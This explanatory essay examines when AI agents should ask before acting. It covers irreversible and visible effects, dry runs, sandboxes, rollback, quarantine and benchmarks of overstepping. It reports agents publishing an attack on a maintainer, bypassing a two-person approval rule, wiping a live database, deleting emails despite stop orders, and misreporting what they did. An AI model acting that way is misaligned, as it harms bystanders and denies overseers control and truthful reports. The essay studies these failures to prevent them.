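The theorems fit language-model agents in live systems less well than they fit robots, and local generalization is a particular difficulty. The commands to delete "project_old" and "project_new" differ by three letters, yet one may remove unneeded files and the other this week's footage. Plaut and colleagues would answer that a good description of the two situations would place them far apart. Their agent must be able to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones, though it does not need the description itself. They acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations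 remains a major open problem.

Their theorems also assume that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation. The agent with the full drive cannot see whether an editor plans to use the footage on Monday. If two folders look the same to the agent but the editor plans to use only one of them, choosing between them is the two-door problem again.

The mentor in the theorems follows a fixed policy and always shows what it would do, but a manager may change their mind or approve a request without reading it. The agent in the theorems also remembers every answer, which an agent without lasting memory cannot do.

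The theorems are too pessimistic in one respect. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent starts with no knowledge, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about lost files and broken backups. They expect that starting with existing data could greatly improve their limits. An agent in an office might therefore need to ask far fewer questions than the table shows, but the theorems do not establish how many fewer.

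A Blocker for office work would also be slow to train if it learned only from real mistakes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If the principal would have forbidden one in a thousand of those, a reviewer would find one forbidden irreversible call in every 125,000 calls. At ten seconds per call, collecting 120 examples, the number needed for Pong, would take 150 million seconds, or nearly five years without a break. Saunders and colleagues suggest training agents in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would supply examples much faster.

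Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a person need not watch the system all the time. When the system detects that an action could lead to an unfamiliar situation, it can hold the action for a person to review later. This would have been hard in Pong, where the ball keeps moving, but deleting an old folder can usually wait until the manager is available. The system only has to identify, before the command runs, that the deletion needs review.

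## Which effects cannot be undone, and which other people see

Before an agent can hold an action for review, it has to recognise that the action needs review. The command alone is a poor guide. Emailing the manager, for example, takes the same steps as emailing ten thousand customers. The agent also needs to know whether someone can undo the effects, and who will see them in the meantime.

### Four questions about undoing an action

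*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Including cost, there are four questions to ask about an action: can somebody restore the earlier state, who can do it, what will it cost, and will they do it before anyone relies on the change?

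If the agent deletes the project folder and a backup exists, restoring it may have to wait until the colleague who runs the backups returns on Monday. A backup can also become harder to use over time as other people make changes. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Removing the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but it also deleted the new row.

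Without a backup, the video files cannot be restored. The video team might reshoot the footage for 20,000, but that would only replace the files.

A price change is fully reversible only until the first customer relies on it. Suppose an agent running an online shop cuts the price of a camera from $400 to $40 for twenty minutes to see how demand responds, and sixty people order one. The agent can reset the price in a second without anyone's help, but the shop must now either give up $360 on each order, or $21,600 in total, or cancel sixty orders that customers believed were settled, if its terms and the law allow that.

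Someone who sends money usually can't take it back alone. If an agent pays a regular supplier's invoice twice, the supplier will probably return the extra payment or count it towards the next bill. If the agent enters the wrong account number, the company depends on a bank and a stranger to get the money back, even though the command and the amount could be the same as in the first case.

Email is the hardest of these to undo. Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it, but this only delays sending. Once someone has read the message, deleting every copy doesn't change what they know. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any message meant for outsiders in the most serious of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

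A correction can also take up other people's time. Willison (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a café and often responds to its own ordering mistakes by sending suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". The agent may get the order changed, but the suppliers do part of the work of correcting it.

### Why visible effects are a separate reason to ask

Many effects that other people see are also irreversible, but an effect can be one without the other. If an agent permanently deletes the manager's only copy of some old personal notes, the manager bears the loss and could have agreed to the risk beforehand. If the agent renames a shared folder and changes the name back an hour later, the change has been undone, but thirty people may have spent part of that hour looking for their files. The manager has much less right to accept that risk on their behalf.

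An agent also sends messages in its principal's name. A customer who receives an offer from a company's agent will reasonably treat it as the company's offer, and may not care that the agent was only testing how people respond.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. Among the cases where agents worked with little human involvement, some harmed people who had never used the agent, and some involved actions that nobody could undo. The databases contain only reported incidents, so they can't show how common such harm is.

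### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In the agent's own test, the change made one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's maintainers, rejected the change because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers.

According to its log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent next researched Shambaugh's earlier contributions, published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and gatekeeping, and linked to the post from the closed request. The agent also wrote in the log, "Made it a permanent public record." Its next steps included watching whether Shambaugh responded or hardened his position. So the post was partly a trial action, although its main purpose was to pressure him.

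The agent could have deleted the page in a minute, but that would not have undone its effects. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that AI had invented. It admitted this and withdrew the article. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh says he spent hours that same day writing a reply. He already knew that the author was an AI agent and had the time and skill to answer it, advantages many people would not have.

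The agent later published an apology (Willison, 2026). An apology may repair a relationship, but people who read the first post won't necessarily read the apology. Shambaugh, whom the first post injured, asked the hosting site GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record, so he did not want everything deleted.

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month. He called the project a "social experiment", apologised, and said he hadn't started the post or read it before publication. Shambaugh believes this. His analysis of the account's activity shows that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which suggests the agent was running by itself but doesn't rule out an earlier instruction to retaliate.

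The operator's instruction file told the agent to work things out first and ask only if it was stuck. It also told the agent not to be unpleasant or leak private information, and called everything else "fair game". An agent with a working blog isn't stuck, so the first instruction gave it no reason to ask before publishing. The operator then let it run for six more days. The maintainers decided that the code improvement was too fragile to be worth merging anyway.

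### The AI Village emails

The Rathbun agent was hostile, but friendly messages can also go wrong. In the AI Village project, several AI agents work on open-ended goals with their own computers and email accounts. From 22 to 26 December 2025, their goal was to do as many acts of kindness as possible for a variety of people, and to get confirmation that each was appreciated. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and teachers.

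On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the events from the project's records. Claude found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes. It typed the message over several sessions and checked that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. Pike replied in public that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained.

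According to the project's day-by-day account, which Claude wrote and which may contain errors, the agents had heard mostly silence until then and had taken it as a good sign. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts of kindness and one confirmed warm response, from someone in a chair-caning business. As with the deleted folders, silence was weak evidence, because most people who dislike an unwanted email just delete it.

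Adam Binksmith, who helped create AI Village, said that people reacted more negatively to the emails than the team expected. Some recipients and readers seem to have minded that a machine was thanking them at all. Binksmith also thought that the emails had wasted very little time, which is probably right, since three hundred emails at a minute each would take five hours in total. But the time lost is a poor measure of how much the emails bothered people.

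The emails also confused people about who had sent them. They carried the name Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. An agent can therefore damage the reputation of a company that isn't its principal.

Asking the principal might not have prevented this. The organisers had told the agents to be kind to many different people, so the emails were arguably within their delegated authority, but they went against accepted practice among the recipients. Binksmith defends giving the agents email accounts on the grounds that nobody can learn how well they do real tasks if they can't contact the real world. Willison answers that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and should review such messages before they go out. The team had earlier evidence from November, when the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and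 games journalists. Most contained errors, although many went to addresses the agents had made up. After the December complaints, the team told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and Binksmith said it should probably have done so earlier.

### Test patches for Linux

People have made the same mistake without AI. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether the volunteers and engineers who review changes to Linux would notice deliberate flaws. They sent four patches, or proposed changes, under false names. Reviewers stopped three of them, and the fourth was correct by accident because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break.

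No flawed patch entered Linux, so no code had to be undone. But the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board described considerable harm in a report that Lu (2021), one of the researchers, quoted and largely confirmed. One reviewer thought the sender was a beginner and spent time explaining how to fix the patch. The board found it especially hurtful that this effort to teach was wasted.

The greater harm came in April 2021, when researchers from the same group sent several patches from a different project. The patches were poor but submitted in good faith, and many developers assumed that the tests had started again. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, asked others to stop accepting patches from the university, and the community re-reviewed 435 earlier contributions. It found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing, while most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered.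 TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that over 80 developers helped. Finding the 39 faulty contributions was useful, but the review took time that nobody had planned to spend.

In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers apologised and explained that they hadn't asked first because reviewers who knew about the test would have looked out for the patches. Warning the reviewers would have made it hard to see an honest reaction, but the researchers could have asked a senior maintainer to approve the study without telling the reviewers. They called it a mistake not to have found a way to consult the community.

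Kroah-Hartman (2021) replied that there was nothing further to discuss until the university had taken the steps that the Linux Foundation required. Pavel Machek (2021), another kernel developer, objected that the researchers had deceived nobody in 2021 and asked whether the community owed them an apology too. Machek has a good point about the later patches, but the first test had changed how people read everything else the group sent, and the researchers couldn't restore trust by withdrawing their paper.

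### Waterlines and doors

One well-known management rule of thumb for deciding which actions need consultation comes from W. L. Gore & Associates, the company that makes Gore-Tex, which compares itself to a ship. Employees may drill a hole above the waterline on their own judgement, because the ship will survive a mistake there. They must consult colleagues before drilling below the waterline, where a mistake could sink the ship.

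In a letter to shareholders published in 2016, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos compared decisions to doors. A one-way door is a decision that people can't easily reverse, and Bezos wanted them to make such decisions slowly and with consultation. A two-way door is a decision they can reverse if they dislike the result, so he thought individuals or small groups should make it quickly. Bezos also warned that large companies tend to treat every decision as a one-way door, which makes them slow and discourages them from experimenting.

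The waterline concerns the size of the damage and the doors concern whether people can undo it, so the two rules can give different results. Permanently deleting a temporary file is a one-way door well above the waterline. An outage can be reversible and still fall below the waterline. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, while fixing a bug in 2025, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The service came back, but customers could not recover the lost time. It therefore makes sense for an agent to stop if an action is either a one-way door or below the waterline.

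Neither rule does much to protect strangers. The thank-you emails did not endanger AI Village, so someone considering only the risk to the project would have allowed them. Both rules also depend on knowing whether an action could seriously damage the organization or whether it can be undone, and a new employee or an agent may not know.

### Labels that software can read

Some systems try to give software this knowledge through labels. The oldest labels in wide use come from HTTP, the protocol that browsers and many agent tools use to communicate with websites. Each request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit something, PUT to replace something or DELETE to remove it. RFC 9110 (2022), the current standard, calls a method safe if the caller is asking only to read, as with GET. It calls a method idempotent if making the same request several times has the same intended effect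 as making it once.

An idempotent request can still be irreversible. DELETE is idempotent because deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once. Knowing whether a request is idempotent helps an agent decide whether to retry it after losing its connection. Repeating a DELETE should do no further damage, but repeating a POST might pay an invoice twice.

The Model Context Protocol has four similar labels, called hints, for agents' tools. The table shows what the HTTP terms and these hints mean, and what an agent can't learn from them.

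| Label | Meaning | What the agent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (HTTP) | The caller asks only to read | Whether the site really changes nothing, and what the request reveals |
| Idempotent (HTTP and the protocol) | Repeating the call has no further intended effect | Whether anyone can undo the first call |
| Read-only (the protocol) | The tool does not change its environment | Whether the material is private, or whether someone will notice the reading |
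| Destructive (the protocol) | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | Whether a backup exists |
| Open-world (the protocol) | The tool deals with things outside a closed system | Whether people outside will notice, since a web search and a public post can both count |

A supplier could honestly label an email tool as non-destructive, because sending an email only adds something. An agent that looked only at the destructive hint would then treat the thank-you note to Pike as harmless.

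The HTTP standard forbids site owners from letting a GET request delete anything, but a badly built site may allow it anyway. In the Model Context Protocol, the tool's supplier writes the hints, so they are only as trustworthy as the supplier. If a hint is missing, the agent's software is supposed to assume the more dangerous case. Neither system requires an independent party to check the labels.

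Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints for 481 real tools with their own five reversibility classes. The two disagreed for 118 tools, about a quarter. If an agent had to ask for approval to use tools above a certain class and relied on the hints to decide, it would have failed to ask about 20 tools that needed approval under the researchers' classes, and asked about 41 that didn't.

These aren't clearly errors in the hints, because the researchers' list is itself a draft. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched, and 67 of the others were stricter. The reasons included different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the particular workplace, so nobody can determine them by looking at a tool.

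A label on one tool also doesn't show what several calls do together. An agent that reads a private file and then puts its contents in a web request has used two tools that only read, but the site's owner now has the data. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that requires approval before an agent that has read data contacts an unapproved destination. They applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in tests that included attacks on the agent. The guard would have required approval for all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The guard caught the 11 additional harmful actions because it treats web requests as a way for data to leak, so its advantage depends on that assumption.

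### Whether models can tell the difference

Most tests of agents reveal little about whether a model can recognise an irreversible action. According to *Always-On Agents*, several established benchmarks count a payment, deletion or outside message as correct if it completes the task, even when nobody could later trace and repair it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) varies the share of reversible tools in its tasks from 100% to 25%, but the researchers label each tool's reversibility, so the test doesn't measure whether agents can judge it on their own.

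*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer by testing whether models notice that a harmless-looking step removes an option. The models played through 60 short stories in which they could read some records and then travel back in time to change events. Under one rule, whatever they had read would stay true. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that may have been left behind. An agent can travel back and load it onto the van, unless it has already looked at a photo showing the head still in the hall. Looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

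Thirty of the stories had a record that the models should have left alone. DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and the older GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood the rule but didn't apply it before looking. After reading the wrong record, they almost always gave up the blocked change or tried it while saying that it would fail.

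A one-sentence reminder next to the rule prevented between a third and a half of these three models' mistakes. Putting the same reminder under every record worked much better, reducing their mistake rates to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. The reminder didn't name the dangerous record, and the models still read most of the records they needed. None of the reminders helped GPT-4o-mini. The test involved time travel, so these percentages don't carry over to deleting folders in an office. But the result suggests that a warning beside each tool may work better than a general rule at the top of an agent's instructions.

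Agents can also be wrong about what they have already done. Vanlightly recounts how an AI deleted a user's database and told him the data was gone forever. The user tried the rollback anyway and got everything back. *Agents of Chaos* describes the opposite mistake, in which agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. One of them had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program instead. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found that some took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. So a principal shouldn't rely only on an agent's answer about whether an action can be undone.

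The table below gives an example of each combination of reversible or irreversible and private or visible effects. The case for asking first is usually weakest when the effects are reversible and private, and strongest when they are irreversible and visible. An action's category can also change while the agent is working, as it did with the camera's price when the first customer placed an order.

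| | Private | Visible to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reformatting the manager's own draft after saving the earlier version | Renaming a shared folder for an hour |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting the manager's only copy of some personal notes | Publishing an attack on a named person |

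## Previews, copies, staged changes and undo

An agent can often change a risky action so that a mistake would be private and easy to reverse. For example, before deleting a project folder, it could list what the command would remove, try the command on a copy, or move the folder somewhere safe for a month. If a trial is within the task and can't harm anyone, the agent can run it without asking and save its question for a step that might do harm.

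### Dry runs and predictions

Some cloud platforms already let users preview a command with a dry run. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for undoing agents' actions, suggested that other online services offer dry runs too, so that users could see what an agent's action would do before approving it.

A preview can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. If the agent lists the folder's contents at 2:00 and an editor saves a new file there at 2:10, a deletion at 2:15 will remove a file that was not on the list. A dry run may also show only the direct effects. The list would probably not show that another program copies every deletion to a second office overnight.

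If a service has no dry run, a model can try to predict the result. *R-WoM* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several actions, predicts what would follow each one, and picks the action with the highest estimated reward. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), the agent discards any action whose predicted result breaks a safety rule, and does not act if no actions remain.

A model with no information about the video team's Monday deadline can't predict that a deletion would make the team miss it. Agents may also make poor use of the predictions available to them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents choose whether to simulate an action before committing to it, and found that they failed to make good use of this option.

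### Sandboxes and copied databases

In a sandbox, the agent runs the command on a copy and then throws the copy away. This gives it real results, including errors that a prediction might miss.

Copying a large database takes a lot of resources, so GoEX had a model write a small imitation of it. The system ran a command on the imitation, then the proposed undo command, to check whether the undo worked. But the same model wrote both the undo command and the imitation, so the imitation could lack the kind of record that would make the undo fail.

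A full copy avoids this problem but holds the same private information as the original, so it needs the same protection. If the sandbox has an internet connection, a program running in it could send real emails to the customers whose addresses are in the copy.

### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot is a saved record of a system at one moment. The agent works on the live system, and if something goes wrong, someone restores the earlier state.

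*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent do this itself. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves the files and the agent's context, meaning the text the model is working from. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a note on what it has learned. Without the note, the restored context would contain no record of the mistake, and the agent might repeat it.

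On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 finished 62.2% and GPT-5.4 mini 33.7% when they had to continue from whatever state they had reached. Both did better with AgentRewind, which also beat restarting from scratch with notes. But AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't take back a request the agent has already sent to another service.

Restoring files can also miss some changes. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of rollback on five prepared failures, with 15 trials of each kind. Two standard restore commands in Git, a widely used version-control system, left a median of 73 differences from the original, and the task could not resume in any trial. When the researchers added a command that removes leftover files, the task resumed in 12 of 15 trials. The other three trials involved a changed file permission, which Git did not restore.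 The researchers' own system, Cordon, passed all 15 trials, and the rollback itself took about four milliseconds.

Restoring a saved copy can erase colleagues' later work, so Waghmare and Sufi tested two more careful methods. One restored a file only if nobody else had changed it after the agent did. The other merged the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. If the edits were on the same line, both methods left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

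The snapshot also has to survive the mistake. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) describes an April 2026 case in which an agent deleted a company's live data along with its backups.

### Transactions and delayed sending

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The system holds the changes until a person or an automatic check commits them, which makes them permanent, or discards them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this idea from databases to an agent's whole task, which commits only if it has met its conditions. Discarding a transaction is a more reliable way to undo changes than running a reversing command written by a model, but Patil and colleagues note that other users of a database may have to wait while a transaction is open.

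Cordon puts file changes in a separate copy that the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It then checks the changes and actions together. In one test, an agent ran a clean-up command inside a folder where it was allowed to work, so a simple permission check could have let the command through. Cordon found that the command would delete more files than the policy allowed and discarded the deletions.

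The researchers built 45 tasks that each contained a risky step. An agent with no protection took the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14 of these actions in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With it, they took 31.4 seconds when the user approved the risky steps and 23.6 seconds when the user rejected them, because a rejection ended the work early. The researchers designed both the tasks and Cordon, so it may be less effective against risks they did not think of. Cordon also can't undo changes made by tools whose effects it can't observe.

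*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. When an agent books a holiday, the system reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately because those reservations can be cancelled, though the hotel charges a fee. It holds the confirmation email until everything else has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, Atomix sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This works only if someone has correctly labelled email as irreversible.

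Delaying a message gives a person time to catch a mistake if someone checks the outbox. The delay doesn't test how customers will react, because they haven't received the message.

Undo can also let an agent explore more freely. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) applies it to agents that repair cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), each repair attempt is a limited transaction, and an undo agent keeps a list of the steps so that it can reverse them based on a severity score. STRATUS repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of tests.

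### When an action stops halfway

An action that fails partway through is harder to undo, because the agent may not know which steps took effect. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 143 cases, from a simulated set of apps, in which an agent's code had changed something before it hit an error. In 30 of them, the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for sampling, the estimated rate is 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

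In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In four it deleted the user's data, for instance by emptying a shopping cart that held items from before the task, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the cases came from older models or from the small open model gpt-oss-20b, so the rate could be quite different for current models.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, in which a service carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of their tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost in a task they could otherwise complete, they recovered only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials, which for a wire transfer means paying twice.

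A request can carry a key that lets the service recognise a repeat. In the three workflows where the service supported such keys, the models always recovered and never duplicated anything. The success rate across all 12 workflows was only 53.5%, largely because many of the other services ignored the keys.

When 30% of tool calls had faults, Atomix completed 57% of 30 simulated shop tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%. Six other methods achieved this on between 0% and 7% of the tasks.

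### Releasing a change to a few people first

A staged release means giving a change to a small share of users, measuring what happens to them, and then extending or withdrawing the change. Suppose an agent rewrites the payment page of a shop with 20,000 customers, and the new page fails for one customer in 200. If the shop released the page to everyone, it would fail for about 100 people.

If 1% of customers, or 200 people, get the new page first, only one of them is likely to have a problem, and there is a 37% chance that none will. A 5% release reaches 1,000 people and has a better than 99% chance of revealing the fault, but about five payments would fail. A larger first stage is more likely to reveal the problem but harms more people, and it will still miss a fault that appears only when the monthly invoices go out.

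Unlike a dry run or a sandbox, a staged release affects real people. It reduces the harm from a trial, but running it still requires authority.

### Putting the folder in quarantine

The agent with the full drive can't delete 5% of the folder to see what happens, since losing a few video files could spoil the whole project. It could use quarantine instead, which means moving the folder out of use without destroying it:

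1. The agent records the folder's location and access settings, and checks that no program is using it.
2. It moves the folder to a quarantine area and leaves a note in the old location explaining who moved it, how to get it back and when it is due for deletion.
3. It moves one file back and opens it, to make sure that restoring works.
4. It tells the manager what it has done and waits 30 days.
5. If nobody has asked for the folder, it asks the manager for permission to delete it.

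If the chance that the video team needs the footage is 5%, as before, and returning it costs 50, quarantining the folder has the same expected cost as deleting it with a full backup. So the agent can reasonably move the folder without asking, as long as the instruction to free space covers moving it.

Deleting the footage is different, because asking first costs much less than the expected loss. Suppose that anyone who needs the footage has an 80% chance of complaining during its 30 days in quarantine. If nobody complains, the chance that someone needs it falls from 5% to about 1%. Reshooting would still cost 20,000, so deleting the footage without asking has an expected loss of about 208, while asking costs 10.

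The agent's session will probably end long before the 30 days are up, so the date has to go in a calendar or a scheduled job. Moving the folder off the full drive to cheaper storage would solve the manager's problem immediately, and perhaps nobody would ever need to delete it.

### Undo or a confirmation prompt

Interface designers have long argued that undo serves people better than a prompt asking whether they are sure. The prompt interrupts every action, including the correct ones, and appears before people can see the result. It also encourages them to confirm out of habit.

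Suppose someone deletes 200 files in a week, two of them by mistake. Answering a five-second confirmation prompt for every deletion would take nearly 17 minutes and might not prevent either mistake. If restoring a file takes a minute, undoing both mistakes would take two minutes.

Patil and colleagues make a similar argument about agents. People find it hard to judge code before it runs, so it may be easier to let the agent act, look at the result and reverse it if necessary. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accept that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

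Undo can't reverse effects that have already left the system. *L3M* (2026) has a separate category for actions where the software can restore the agent's own state, but the effect may already be visible outside it. For actions that nobody can undo, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting access, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it. A confirmation prompt is still useful for such actions, and people are more likely to read it if prompts are rare.

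An undo command also has to work. For each new kind of action, GoEX had a model write a command to reverse it, then recorded whether the command succeeded. This was meant to keep the model from being wrong more than once, but a single failure can cause a permanent loss if the action deletes the only copy of something.

Whether undo works can depend on small details. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a more elaborate editor. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that if an agent can restore the earlier state exactly, it should act without asking and notify the principal afterward. If recovery would need somebody else, they suggest it should ask each time.

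Few agents have been able to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* found some kind of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and rollback of effects on outside systems was even rarer.

### A live database used as a disposable one

All of these methods fail if the agent is wrong about where it is working. In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent was using a tool called Prisma to repair the database's structure.

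The agent wiped all 22 tables in the live database with "prisma migrate diff", a command that sounds like a harmless preview because it compares two versions of a database's structure. For this work, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent had given Prisma the live database's address as the shadow.

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that the site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of files, so two tables disappeared completely. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, which took unplanned time.

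The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post. If it is accurate, asking the agent to use only a test database might not have been enough, because the agent was treating the live one as disposable. A credential without access to the live database would have prevented the accident.

### A test inbox that was too small

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had a problem with her workflow even though she had tried it on a safe "toy" inbox before using it on her real one.

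Yue told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". In a post reproduced by Willison, she says this had worked well on a toy inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's text limit. By her account, the agent lost her original instruction during compaction.

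An OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails, according to Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her as saying that she had to run to her computer to stop it.

Compaction may not have been the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user she had removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find but might have missed something. The agent said afterwards that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because the agent may have just agreed with what she had told it.

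In The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue calls the incident a "rookie mistake" and says weeks of success with the toy inbox made her overconfident. Those weeks were good evidence about small inboxes, but they could not reveal a fault that appeared only when the conversation became too long. A full-size copy of the real inbox, disconnected from her account, would have been a much better test.

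### What to check before a trial

Antipov's article recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, dry runs, and approval before any command that deletes data or changes a database's structure. Before an agent treats a place as safe for a trial, it should also check several things itself:

- **The location.** The agent should read the address from the connection it is about to use, and compare it with a list of live systems. A folder named "test" or a note from an earlier session is not enough.
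- **The credential.** If the same credential also works on the live system, one wrong address can turn a test into an accident.
- **The command.** The agent should find out what the command does to every file or database it is given, including any that it treats as temporary.
- **The connections.** A copy may still be able to send emails, take payments or start jobs elsewhere.
- **The way back.** Someone should have restored something from the backup recently, and the agent's credential should not be able to delete that backup.
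- **The resemblance.** The copy should match the live system in whatever could change the result, such as its size, permissions, software versions and other users.

If the agent can't confirm the first five, it should treat the place as live. If only the last is in doubt, the trial is safe to run, but its success doesn't show that the same action will be safe in the live system.

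## How often current agents go ahead when they should ask

Checks before a trial help only if the agent runs them and stops when it finds a problem. An agent under-escalates when it takes a consequential action that its principal would have wanted it to ask about first. It over-escalates when it asks but its principal would have preferred it to keep working. Several research groups measured such behaviour in 2026. The rates they found vary from 0.2% to about 60%, largely because the groups counted different things in different situations.

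### Doing more than the task allowed

Zhang and colleagues, who described the assistant that deleted a user's promotional emails, built a test called AuthorizationBench from 44 reported cases like that one, in which an agent exceeded its instructions. They expanded the cases into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. The agent's tools allow those actions, but no task requires them. A simulated user replies if the agent contacts it, and refuses anything outside the task.

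In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and allows it to read a programming forum but not to post there. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then gave the user the correct fix. Anyone who looked only at the fix would call this run a success.

Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions). The agent took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

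Skill at the tasks did not reduce overstepping. Three of the models finished about 95% of their tasks, and agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost the same as the overall rate. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it either, since the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The agents may have used the extra reasoning to work on the task, as GPT-5.4-mini apparently did when more reasoning led it to ask fewer questions.

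Agents also overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures in the task led them to overstep more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted by the researchers did (17.6%), so a filter against attacks would miss much of the problem.

The agents contacted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area. Agents may have asked mainly in tasks where the limit was easy to see, so the difference doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping. Since the user would have refused the action, some of the agents that both asked and overstepped presumably asked about something else.

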